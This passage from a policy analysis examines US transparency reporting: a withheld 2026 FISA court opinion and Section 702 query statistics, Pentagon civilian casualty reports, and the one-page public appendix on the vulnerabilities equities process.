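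The lapse also had little immediate effect on surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition rule in the 2008 law that created the program keeps existing court orders, and the instructions based on them, in force until they expire. Phone and internet companies must still hand over messages, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses. The March approval lasts a year, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

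So the threat to end the program, normally Congress's strongest means of pressure, had lost much of its force before anyone made it. EPIC has pointed out that the public could not read the order that kept the program running.

### When the 180 days ended

Critics say the deadline passed on September 13, 180 days after the court issued the opinion. Both the Brennan Center and Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, treat that date as the statutory deadline.

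The statute does not clearly set a September deadline, because its 180 days run from the start of the declassification review. The September date comes from an official fact sheet, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, which lists among the 2024 reforms a duty to review significant opinions for public release "within 180 days of issuance". In July, Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, seemed to accept the same reading when he answered "Yes" to a written question about whether he would declassify the ruling by the 180-day deadline.

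The fact sheet and the official's written answer show how the government understood its duty, and the two 2025 releases are consistent with that understanding. But neither document can amend the statute, and a government lawyer could disown the fact sheet and rely on the statute's text. As of September 13, officials had clearly broken their own stated commitment. They may also have broken the law, depending on when the review began, but they have not published that date.

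The Cotton-Warner letter narrows the possibilities. Its text, printed in Ron Wyden's office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, tells the two departments that they "are currently conducting" the review. If that was true on April 30, the 180 days had run out by October 27 at the latest:

| If the review began | Evidence | 180 days ended |
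|---|---|---|
| March 17 | Fact sheet counts from issuance | September 13 |
| April 30 or earlier | Cotton and Warner describe the review as under way | October 27 or earlier |

The government could reply that the senators were mistaken and that the review began only in mid-July, which would put the deadline at about January 11, 2027. But Cotton is an ally of the program and had no reason to invent a review. Waiting four months to start reviewing an opinion that Congress needed for a vote would also be hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that officials finish "as soon as practicable".

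Officials could also argue that the 180-day deadline applies only to the review and that the law sets no date for publication. They could then have finished the review on time and found nothing they could safely release. Even then, the law would require a waiver and a public summary, and there is no sign that they have published a summary.

The charge that the delay was illegal is therefore weaker for September than the critics suggest, but considerably stronger from late October. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of "breaking the law" on October 29, and by then that was probably correct on either way of counting.

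### The government's reasons

The government has given little explanation. Before the Senate confirmed him as DNI, Jay Clayton said officials were "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" the ruling. The White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not answer questions from *WIRED*, which first reported the senators' October complaint.

The delay may still be defensible. Several agencies have to review such an opinion. For the March 2025 one, ODNI consulted the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center about what had to stay secret. The 2026 opinion reportedly concerns tools at several of these agencies, and a detailed description could show foreign targets how analysts find them. ODNI's leadership also changed twice, from Tulsi Gabbard in March to Pulte in June and then to Clayton. Officials may also prefer to wait for the result of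 a pending appeal, as they did with the 2018 FBI ruling.

These are decent reasons for a slow release with heavy redactions, but not for publishing nothing. The statute makes no exception for appeals, and officials had already published an account of a similar FBI filter in 2025. They had also put the main holding, that the court treats filtering as a search, into unclassified talking points to persuade Congress. It's hard to see why they couldn't give the public a short summary saying the same.

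### What anyone could do about it

Wyden and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote to Clayton and Blanche in October. They accused the administration of breaking the law and gave it until November 6 to explain the delay and name the officials responsible. They also asked why anyone should trust the administration to obey the other limits on Section 702 if it would not follow "this simple statutory directive". The opinion was still secret after the November 6 deadline.

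The senators could set a date but had no way to enforce it. The declassification law has no penalty, and it lets nobody outside the executive branch release an opinion, not even the committees that have had copies since April. Members can discuss the opinion with each other in a secure room, and can hint at it in public, as Wyden has done since April. But Cotton could say that Wyden was misrepresenting the ruling, and nobody outside the classified system could check who was right.

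Wyden's allies outside Congress turned to lobbying and a lawsuit. In October, the advocacy group Demand Progress and 22 other organizations urged congressional leaders not to restore Section 702 while the administration kept the ruling secret. The privacy group EPIC filed a FOIA request for the opinion the same month, got no response from ODNI, and sued in the federal district court in Washington on November 24.

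EPIC has a better case than EFF had in 2018, when it sought the six opinions that the government withheld in full. Nobody disputes that the 2015 duty covers a 2026 ruling, and the talking points make it difficult to argue that every line is secret. But EPIC is suing under FOIA, and EFF could not use FOIA to enforce the declassification duty. The judge can order ODNI to process the request, and ODNI can then release a redacted copy or claim that the whole opinion is classified. Even a successful suit could take as long as EFF's did, while Congress could vote on Section 702 within weeks.

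Congress had still not decided in early December whether to renew the program. Clayton, Blanche and the CIA director had written to Congress in November asking it to restore the program and warning that delay would endanger lives. Two of the three were withholding the court's latest assessment of it. Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the program, wanted a vote before the new Congress arrived, because Democrats had done well in the midterm elections and a later bill would be "a very different 702". Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported that more than 25 groups had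 asked Congress on November 12 to keep the renewal out of the defense bill.

As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include the renewal. If it does, Congress may well vote before the public can read the opinion. If renewal is left to the new Congress, members will be negotiating as the March 17 expiry approaches. They could then make release of the opinion a condition of renewal, while the agencies are at risk of losing the program.

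## Yearly surveillance statistics: what the published numbers show and miss

ODNI published its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) two weeks after the surveillance court issued the opinion that officials are still withholding. The report gives 2025 totals for court orders, surveillance targets and searches for Americans' messages. Congress was due to decide on Section 702 the month the report came out, and members who could not discuss the opinion in public could still quote these totals.

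### A duty with a fixed date

The DNI published the first of these reports in June 2014, a year after the Snowden leak, although no law required it then. The 2015 USA FREEDOM Act required most of the figures, and Congress added others in 2018 and 2024. ODNI's civil liberties office produces the reports.

Section 1873 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the DNI to post online every April the number of surveillance orders in the previous calendar year and a "good faith estimate" of the number of targets. For Section 702, the DNI must also estimate how many search terms about known Americans the agencies used to retrieve the contents of messages, and how many times they searched metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for information about an American. The office that administers the federal courts publishes a separate report on the applications that the surveillance court granted,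 modified or denied.

These terms are stricter than the ones for court opinions because the deadline does not depend on when officials start a review, and the DNI has no national-security waiver. Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, declassified the 2025 statistics, and ODNI published them on April 1, the first day the law allows.

The original law exempted the FBI from counting its searches for Americans, although the FBI ran far more of them than any other agency. ODNI voluntarily began publishing FBI figures, starting with those for 2021. In 2024 Congress ended the exemption, effective January 2025, and ordered the FBI to produce its own yearly breakdown, which becomes public after a declassification review.

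### More targets, fewer recorded searches

In 2025 the agencies targeted an estimated 349,823 foreigners under Section 702, 20% more than in 2024. The estimate for 2017 was 129,080, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (2019), and ODNI has reported an increase every year except 2020. Surveillance that needs an individual court order is tiny in comparison, with 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were Americans. (In these statistics an American, officially a "U.S. person", can be a citizen, a permanent resident or a US company.)

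The FBI's recorded searches for Americans have gone the other way:

| Year ending in November | Original count | Count without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 852,894 |
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The original counts come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article that argues for a warrant requirement. The recounted figures for the earlier years appear in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a Justice Department inspector general report that Congress ordered in 2024.

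The FBI used to count every search. Since the report for 2022 it has counted each distinct search term once, no matter how many employees used it or how often. Removing the repeats cut the 2021 figure by about 13% and the 2022 figure by about 40%, so old numbers can't be converted into new ones with a fixed ratio. In the right-hand column, the FBI counted 2022 and 2023 the same way, and the number still fell by more than half, to 57,094. The change of method therefore doesn't explain that drop, although Just Security links the two.

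One investigation, into foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure, accounted for most of the jump in searches in 2021. Much of the other change in the yearly counts reflects the FBI's software settings and approval rules. Until 2021, the FBI's systems searched Section 702 messages unless an employee opted out, and many employees unknowingly ran improper searches of them. That summer, the FBI reversed the default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches, and the count then fell sharply. The next steep fall came after April 2024, when staff began needing a lawyer's approval for almost every search for an American.

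Fewer searches could mean that agents have stopped running unjustified ones, or that they have also stopped running useful ones. Several FBI and Justice Department employees told the inspector general they worried that agents were skipping useful searches because of long approval forms, constant audits and fear of the penalties for improper searches, which some colleagues called "FISA jail". But none of the interviewed employees who run searches admitted to being reluctant themselves, and nobody has systematically studied the reasons for the decline.

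Even simple statistics are easy to misdescribe, as the 2025 increase in FBI searches of Americans' data shows. ODNI calls the increase slight, though it was 34%. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), which broke the news from an FBI letter to Congress, describes searches rising from 5,518 in December 2024 to 7,413 in November 2025, but those figures are totals for two successive years, not counts for those months.

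Focusing on the FBI can also hide what other agencies do. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) led with the drop in the FBI's 2024 figures. In 2024, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center more than doubled the number of terms about Americans that they approved or used to search message contents, from 3,755 to 7,845. The number was 7,724 in 2025, slightly more than the FBI's total.

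### How the same event produces different totals

ODNI illustrates its counting rules with an imaginary example. Analysts search three times for John Doe's email address, once for his second address and twice for Mary Doe's. That makes six searches, three search terms and two people. When agencies search the contents of messages, the law requires them to report the number of search terms, which here is three. For searches of metadata alone, it requires the number of searches, which here would be six. No rule requires them to report the number of people, which is probably what most readers want to know.

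The FBI's current figure could be well above the number of Americans it searched for, though Just Security treats it as an approximate count of them. ODNI points out that one person might account for ten search terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The NSA also counts every term its lawyers approve, even if no analyst ever uses it.

Another counting rule inflates the FBI's total. Staff can run many searches at once as a "batch job", and if any of them concerns an American, the FBI's systems count them all as searches for Americans. A batch with 49 foreigners and one American adds 50 to the total. The FBI ran 3,486 approved batch searches in the year to November 2025, but ODNI does not break them down by nationality.

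The term "target" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a person, a group or a foreign government, so an organization with thousands of members may count as one target. But someone with four email accounts counts as four until analysts learn that the accounts belong to the same person.

The number of court orders is the least informative of the published statistics. The surveillance court issued three Section 702 orders in 2025, one of which was a refusal. The other two covered all the year's new approvals, for a program with hundreds of thousands of targets. The courts' report counts each category of intelligence a judge approves as a separate order, so the March 2025 ruling is one order in ODNI's report and three under the courts' rule.

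The figures for business records show how much the choice of unit matters. From 2024 to 2025, orders fell from eight to three and targets from five to three. The number of "unique identifiers", such as phone numbers and email addresses, rose from 63,260 to 268,369, because this count includes people who were in contact with a target. A reader who saw only the number of orders would think this surveillance had shrunk. Congress requires a count of identifiers for business records and for devices that log whom a target contacts, but not for Section 702, where it would reveal much more.

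### The FBI filter that nobody counted

Every counting rule depends on officials recognizing that a search has happened. The FBI's main database of Section 702 messages had a "participants filter" until the FBI switched it off in early 2025, and officials failed to recognize that using it was a search. An agent who selected a case file, or a foreign target's phone number or email address, saw a list of the people who had been in contact with that target, and could pick a name and read that person's messages. Agents could do this without entering a reason or getting a lawyer's approval, and the database kept no record of the search.

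Justice Department lawyers have no access to this database, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it. After learning of the filter, they did not tell the surveillance court until early 2025 that each use was a search under the law. The FBI then rebuilt the filter to record each use and request the usual approvals, and turned it back on later that year.

The missing searches can never be counted because there are no records of them. The filter was in use by August 2024 and stayed on until early 2025, so the totals for both years are probably too low. It is unclear how long the filter had been running before August 2024. ODNI's 2026 report gives both years' totals without mentioning the filter. Just Security correctly concludes that the true totals are unknown. The Brennan Center adds that the 2025 totals for the NSA and CIA are also incomplete, if press accounts of the withheld March 2026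 ruling on similar tools are right.

The 90% fall in 2024 is less certain than the much larger fall from nearly three million in 2021, which is almost certainly real. According to DOJ OIG, between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 messages in the year to April 2025. To cancel out the whole fall between 2023 and 2024, each of them would have had to use the filter on roughly 20 to 35 different Americans whom the FBI had not otherwise counted. That is possible, but there is no evidence that it happened, and if agents were already using the filter in 2023, that year's figure is also too low.

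### Compliance rates of 98.6% and 98.9%

The agencies have also published how often the FBI follows the rules. In October 2025 the inspector general reported that Justice Department lawyers had reviewed 9,089 FBI searches for Americans from the first year of the 2024 law and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The agencies' fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026) gives a rate of 98.9%. It is dated March 19, two days after the court's still-secret ruling.

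The details behind the first figure are fairly reassuring. Of the 127 violations, 68 failed the legal standard for a search. Typing errors caused 37 of those, and in 13 cases staff had left the search too broad, mostly by forgetting a limit that a lawyer had approved. The FBI lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18 cases. Most of the remaining violations were searches made without a lawyer's approval, many of them in the first two months of the new rule. The office that reviewed the searches had also exposed the FBI's earlier abuses, so it had no obvious habit of leniency. The inspector general relied on that office's judgments and did not check individual searches.

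But the compliance rate covers only searches that FBI staff had labeled as being about Americans. It leaves out filter searches, and the Justice Department accepted that those about Americans probably broke the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. If there were 1,000 of them in the same year, counting them as violations would lower the rate from 98.6% to about 89%. The department thought that most, though not all, would have met the legal standard for a search, because the filter only narrowed a search that an agent had already made. So leaving them out probably distorts the rate more as a measure of whether staff followed procedure than as a measure of whether searches were justified.

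The yearly count also misses searches about Americans that staff mislabeled. The reviewers checked samples of searches marked as not being about Americans and found that about 0.6% of them were. Multiplying that rate by the total number of searches marked this way would roughly estimate how many Americans the count leaves out, but ODNI does not publish that total. Mislabeling used to be a far bigger problem. In 2021 the reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches, and in over 90% of them staff had failed to mark an American as one.

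DOJ OIG published the 98.6% figure, explained the filter, and warned that one year was too short to show that the FBI's problems were over. The fact sheet gives the higher percentage without mentioning the filter or the warning. Outsiders who want records of the violations may have to sue. The Cato Institute filed a FOIA lawsuit in October 2024 over possible violations from June 2023 onward, and the case was still in court in June 2026 (Cato Institute, 2026).

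### How many Americans' messages the agencies hold

The most important missing number is how many Americans' messages the agencies collect under Section 702. A count of searches shows only how often staff looked for Americans in the collected messages.

The agencies have long said that they cannot produce this number. A commentary from CERL, an ethics and law center at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that nobody knows who took part in a message until a search retrieves it. An email address also does not reveal its owner's nationality. In 2017 Dan Coats, then DNI, told senators that analysts would have to stop other work and investigate people of no intelligence interest just to find out whether they were Americans. Those investigations would invade people's privacy, which the count is meant to protect.

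Critics reply that an estimate from a random sample would be enough. The NSA did something similar in 2011, when its analysts reviewed about 50,000 intercepted items by hand to tell the surveillance court how many purely domestic messages one part of the program was picking up. The agencies also have rules for presuming whether someone is an American when they run a search, and they could apply these rules to a sample.

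The critics have the stronger argument, because the agencies' good objections to an exact count carry little weight against an estimate. The 2015 law accepts estimates for most of its figures. When some agencies can't count their metadata searches, the DNI must publish the numbers that are available, certify publicly that the total cannot be accurate, and explain when a full count is likely. Congress could require the same for Americans' messages.

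For now, the nearest published substitute is the number of NSA intelligence reports that draw on Section 702 and refer to at least one American, which was 4,043 in 2025. That count leaves out every American whose messages the agencies stored without writing a report about them.

### What companies may publish

Phone and internet companies receive the orders, so they could in theory check the government's totals. But the orders usually come with a ban on discussing them. The 2015 law lets companies publish totals only in broad numerical bands, and does not require them to publish anything.

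A company can choose among four formats, which PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* summarizes. Two are twice-yearly reports that divide the orders into categories, in bands of 1,000 or 500. The other two combine categories but use narrower bands, of 250 twice a year or 100 once a year. In the widest format, a company that received one order for message contents would report "0–999", and so would a company that received 900.

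The bands make it harder for a foreign spy to work out which services the government is watching. They also make the companies' reports nearly useless for checking ODNI's figures, especially as companies count accounts while ODNI tries to count the people or groups behind them. A company can publish in a different form if the government agrees, under a clause reproduced in FindLaw's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*.

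### What the numbers were good for

The statistics have had the most influence in Congress. The FBI's 2022 disclosure of up to 3.4 million searches in a year made it hard to describe searches for Americans as a minor side effect of spying on foreigners. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants for reading Americans' messages failed in the House by a single vote. Congress passed milder limits and gave the FBI the new counting duties.

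Both sides now cite the lower figures. Opponents of further limits argue that they show the 2024 reforms worked. Supporters of warrants point out that the government used to warn that courts could not handle hundreds of thousands of applications, and that a few thousand would be much more manageable. Their argument is weaker if the count is incomplete, as they insist it is.

The totals have been much less useful for detecting misuse, since they do not show whether an agent had a good reason for a search. An implausible number can raise suspicion. In September 2021 a surveillance court judge wrote that the FBI's claim to have run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of crime in three months "strains credulity". The judge could demand an explanation, but when the corresponding public count rose from 113 searches in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, readers had only ODNI's statement that all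 of them were run to meet disclosure duties in court cases, which vary from year to year. Justice Department lawyers discovered the participants filter by looking at how the database worked, and an outsider could not have found it from the published totals.

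## Reports in two parts: deaths from air strikes and undisclosed software flaws

The yearly surveillance statistics give totals but no individual cases. Congress sometimes asks for more detail by ordering a report with a public part and a classified part. The Pentagon reports this way on civilians killed by US forces, and the DNI does so on software flaws that agencies find. The Pentagon's report has often been late and incomplete, but outsiders can compare it with their own evidence. The only public part of the software report known to have been released is one page long, and nobody outside the government can check it.

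### How Congress divides a report

Congress usually orders a two-part report by writing that it "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex". The agency that writes the report decides what goes in the annex under the ordinary classification rules, and no outsider reviews its choices.

Congress can also do the reverse and order a classified report with an unclassified appendix. Officials then keep everything secret except the items that the law lists. This can leave them less discretion, because they can't move a figure into the secret part if the statute requires it in the unclassified appendix. But they don't have to publish anything else, so Congress has to know in advance what to ask for.

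Section 6720 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 uses both forms for reports on software flaws. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must describe how agencies choose flaws for review in an unclassified report, which may have a classified annex. The yearly numbers go in a classified report with an unclassified appendix.

An agency can send an unclassified document to Congress without making it public. When Congress passed Section 6720 in December 2019, it required the unclassified appendix but not its publication. Congress added a publication requirement in March 2022, but only for the appendix. The section still doesn't require the DNI to publish the unclassified description of how agencies choose flaws.

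### The yearly report on civilian deaths

Section 1057 of the defense act for fiscal 2018 requires the Pentagon to report by May 1 on civilian casualties from US military operations in the previous year. As Just Security noted before the first report, the law covers every operation "confirmed, or reasonably suspected" to have caused civilian casualties. *Department of Defense Civilian Harm Transparency Act*, a summary by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office of a bill to expand the reports, lists the other required contents. The Pentagon must estimate how many civilians and enemy combatants each operation killed or injured. It must also explain how it investigates reports of harm and makes condolence payments, which it calls "ex gratia" because they are not an admission of fault.

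Congress strengthened the section a year later, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*. The amended law requires the public part to address every item on the list. The Pentagon must release that part when it sends the report to Congress, unless the secretary certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security. So officials can add detail in the classified annex, but they aren't supposed to use it to avoid answering in public.

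The law overlapped with Executive Order 13732, which President Obama had signed in July 2016. Section 3 of the order required the DNI to publish a yearly summary of US strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of the combatants and noncombatants killed. The DNI published two summaries before Obama left office. The Trump administration did not publish the one due in May 2018, and in March 2019 Trump revoked Section 3. The White House called Section 3 one of several "superfluous reporting requirements", since Congress now required a report from the Pentagon.

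Obama's order covered more strikes than Section 1057, which applies only to military operations. The order applied to the whole government, including the CIA, which had carried out many of the drone strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. The president could end the order alone, but Section 1057 survived because only Congress could repeal it. The statute was originally set to expire five years after it passed, but the Pentagon still files reports under it.

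### Official totals and outside estimates

Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of civilian harm, has consistently arrived at higher figures than the Pentagon. In 2021 it estimated that US operations had killed more than 20,000 civilians in nearly two decades of war, according to Just Security. The table compares the Pentagon's figures, as it first published them, with Airwars' estimates for three of the years:

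| Year | Killed, Pentagon | Injured, Pentagon | Killed, Airwars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 499 | 169 | 3,923–6,102 (Iraq and Syria only) |
| 2018 | 120 | 65 | – |
| 2019 | 132 | 91 | – |
| 2020 | 23 | 10 | At least 102 |
| 2021 | 12 | 5 | – |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2025 | 153 | 243 | At least 224 (Yemen only) |

The 2019 figures come from the Department of Defense's *DOD Sends Annual Civilian Casualty Report to Congress*, and the 2024 figures come from Al-Monitor (2026). The gap was widest in 2017, when Airwars' lowest estimate was about eight times the official total. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the Pentagon, because Airwars counted deaths from the whole US-led coalition. But Airwars' figure leaves out Afghanistan, which the Pentagon's includes.

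The Pentagon attributes the differences mostly to method. It counts only harm from weapons that US forces operated, and only where it concludes that civilian casualties were "more likely than not". It argues that monitors often depend on media reports, while its own staff can also use intelligence and operational planning data. Those sources are an advantage, particularly when several air forces have bombed the same town. But staff working from aerial video can easily miss people inside a building, whom a monitor might learn about by interviewing the neighbors.

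Outsiders have sometimes persuaded the Pentagon to change its figures. The military acknowledged that a US air strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 had killed a woman and a child. Civil society groups then supplied more information, and US Africa Command reassessed the strike, examining the video with new methods and interviewing more people. It concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The Pentagon added his death to its record in 2026, along with eight deaths from a January 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq. These corrections took about eight years, but without a published list of dates and places, the groups could not have known which deaths were missing from the official count.

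### The report on 2025

The latest report reached Congress in early August 2026, about three months late. The report on 2021 was also late, coming out in September 2022. Despite the latest delay, the regional commands' findings on Yemen, Iraq, Syria and Latin America were current only as of February 1.

In the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name for itself, officials attributed all 153 deaths to three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025:

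| Date | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| April 17 | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| April 28 | Near Saada | 68 | 47 |

According to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Reed's office, these were the deadliest US-caused incidents for civilians in decades until a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

The department's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the Saada strike, but its description of the strike reverses the numbers. The table is presumably right, because news reports in April 2025 put the toll at 68 dead and 47 wounded at a detention center for African migrants. If the description were correct, the year's total would be 132 deaths instead of 153. The department doesn't mention the detention center, so readers can't tell from its account who was killed.

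Officials seem to have reused some of the previous year's text in the 2026 report. They announce corrections to the 2023 figures but give none. The cost estimate on the cover, $2,450, has the same reference number and date as the one in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025). The date is April 4, 2025, two days before the first of the three strikes. The 2019 report of the same title put the cost at $37,400. Some of the drop probably reflects a smaller number of cases, but it is hard to believe that the Pentagon put much effort into the 2026 report.

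The omissions are more serious. US Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen that nongovernmental groups had reported, and the department disclosed only the number of incidents, not their dates, places or possible death tolls. The law covers operations "reasonably suspected" of causing civilian casualties, which seems to be a lower bar than the "more likely than not" standard that the department applies. If officials take the position that they have no reasonable suspicion until they finish an assessment, a command could keep an incident off the list by leaving the assessment open. The public document also omits the estimates of enemy combatant casualties that the statute calls for, though they may be in a classified annex.

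Airwars counts at least 224 deaths in Yemen, which suggests that some of the open cases will add to the total. The Pentagon's evidence for the three strikes it accepted was not obviously better than Airwars'. Pentagon staff interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the area was contested. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public reporting. Airwars also faces a difficulty in Yemen, because much of the information comes from areas the Houthi movement controls.

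The largest disagreement is over who counts as a civilian. In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats they suspected of carrying drugs from Latin America. According to the military's own announcements, the attacks killed more than 100 people before the end of the year. The Department of War reported no civilian casualties in the region. Its count excludes people who have lost civilian protection by "engaging in hostilities", and it referred readers to a law-of-war manual for the definitions. Many lawyers deny that smuggling drugs counts as engaging in hostilities. Readers can at least see this disagreement, because the strikes and the official count of zero are both public.

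The next report, due on May 1, 2027, will have to cover the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Senator Reed's office cites credible reports that the Minab strike alone killed at least 175 people, most of them children. The Pentagon is poorly prepared to investigate. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to a report that The Intercept obtained. The Intercept reported in May that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm. An anonymous official told The Intercept in August that the 15 unfinished Yemen cases did not "bode well" for the Iran war. Section 1057 requires the Pentagon to publish its findings, but does not guarantee the staff or records needed to investigate.

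### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. When a US agency finds one, it can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into computers for spying, law enforcement or military operations. The risk of keeping it secret is that criminals or a foreign government may find the same flaw.

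The government set up the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP) in 2010 to make these decisions. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests. According to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the process stayed secret until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying a news report that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that protects web traffic. The officials said the process favored disclosure, but it had hardly operated between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the same publication that only the NSA had been reviewing flaws, and had done so internally.

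The current rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). They work as follows:

1. The agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the decision have five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, experts from both sides have seven business days to look for a compromise.
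4. A board from ten departments and agencies approves the agreed recommendation or votes. An agency with a stake can appeal the result through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year.

When an agency learns that someone else is exploiting a flaw that the government has kept secret, discussions must restart by the next business day. The board's members all come from within the government. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, which have uses for secret flaws, and the Treasury, Commerce and Energy departments, which have more reason to want them fixed.

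Some flaws never reach the board because the policy exempts those covered by agreements with partners or connected with sensitive operations. A classified annex defines the exempt categories. According to Zetter Zero Day, agencies can use this exemption for flaws they buy under a nondisclosure agreement. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to other customers would insist on such an agreement, so other buyers may already have some of the flaws the board never sees.

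The process is a policy that a president can change. Congress has legislated only the reporting, including a requirement to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days after an agency significantly changes how it chooses flaws for review.

### A one-page appendix

When the White House published the rules in November 2017, it promised a yearly report with figures that would "further inform the public", according to ITPro Today's *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*. But the rules themselves required a yearly report, with an unclassified summary, only for the participating agencies and White House staff, and said that officials "may" give the reporting to Congress.

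Section 6720 made this a legal duty. Each year the DNI must give the intelligence committees a classified report on how many flaws were submitted for review, how many were disclosed to makers or the public, and how many were exempted from review, by category. The unclassified appendix must give the number of flaws disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. The public therefore can't see or calculate how many flaws agencies kept secret.

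The only appendix known to be public covers fiscal 2023. Senator Ron Wyden published it as the Biden administration was ending, more than a year after that fiscal year closed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws. Of these, 29 were going through the process for the first time, and ten had come up in earlier years. The appendix lists the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. It also cites the wrong section of the law, 6270 instead of 6720.

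ODNI's failure to report how many flaws were patched is hard to excuse. The White House's rules expect the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up, so that the board can judge whether the maker has dealt with it. If agencies do this, ODNI could collect and add up their results. Otherwise, the government is telling companies about dangerous flaws without checking that anyone fixes them. Congress asked only for flaws "known to have been patched", so an incomplete count would have been acceptable. ODNI omitted the number but still declared that the appendix "satisfies" the reporting requirement.

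Zetter Zero Day reported that ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018. ODNI does not appear to have published one for fiscal 2024 or 2025 either. The law may excuse missing years, because the DNI can skip the yearly report if Congress has already received the same information in the process's own annual report. The publication duty covers only an appendix "submitted with" the DNI's report, so if the DNI skips the report, there is arguably no appendix to publish. Nothing public shows whether the DNI has used this exception.

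### What 39 disclosures could mean

The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. If the rate was 90% in fiscal 2023, the board reviewed about 43 flaws and kept about four secret. If the rate had fallen to 50%, the board reviewed 78 and kept 39 secret. ODNI could have published the same page in either case, because the number of disclosed flaws would have been 39 in both.

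The ten reconsidered flaws are the most informative part of the appendix. The board had earlier decided to keep them secret, so agencies could have been exploiting them for a year or more without the software makers' knowledge. Officials did not disclose how long they had held the flaws or why they changed their minds. The flaws may have stopped being useful, or someone else may have started using them, which would be a strong argument for disclosing others sooner. A 2017 RAND study, cited by Zetter Zero Day, found that the flaws in one set a private seller had made available to the government generally lasted seven years or more.

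These ten also make the 90% figure less reassuring. If it counts every flaw that the government eventually discloses, it could include flaws that agencies used for years before disclosing them. An aide to Wyden listed other things the public doesn't know, including how often agencies with hacking missions outvote those that defend networks, and how many decisions come from appeals. Wyden's office thinks even the classified reports give the committees too little information to oversee the process.

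Outsiders would have difficulty seeing a change of policy. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zetter Zero Day that the Trump administration might make keeping flaws secret the default. Healey and Michael Daniel later argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process has to change because AI is about to uncover many more flaws. A yearly total of disclosures would then be even less useful. If agencies found ten times as many flaws but disclosed only half of them, the total would rise about fivefold from a year in which they had disclosed nearly all, and officials could present the increase as greater openness.

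### Why outsiders can check one report and not the other

The difference comes partly from what is being reported. An air strike leaves wreckage, witnesses, and families who know the names of the dead. Airwars would have a list of strikes in Yemen even if the Pentagon published nothing. When an agency keeps a software flaw secret, it usually leaves no trace that an outsider could find. Even when a flaw is patched, the patch doesn't show that the government reported it.

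The rest comes from how Congress wrote the two laws. Section 1057 requires the Pentagon to describe individual operations, so a monitor can compare the official entry for April 28, 2025, with local reports and notice what is missing. If the Pentagon had published only "153 killed", nobody could have found the contradiction in the Saada figures. Section 6720 requires only totals from the DNI, not a list.

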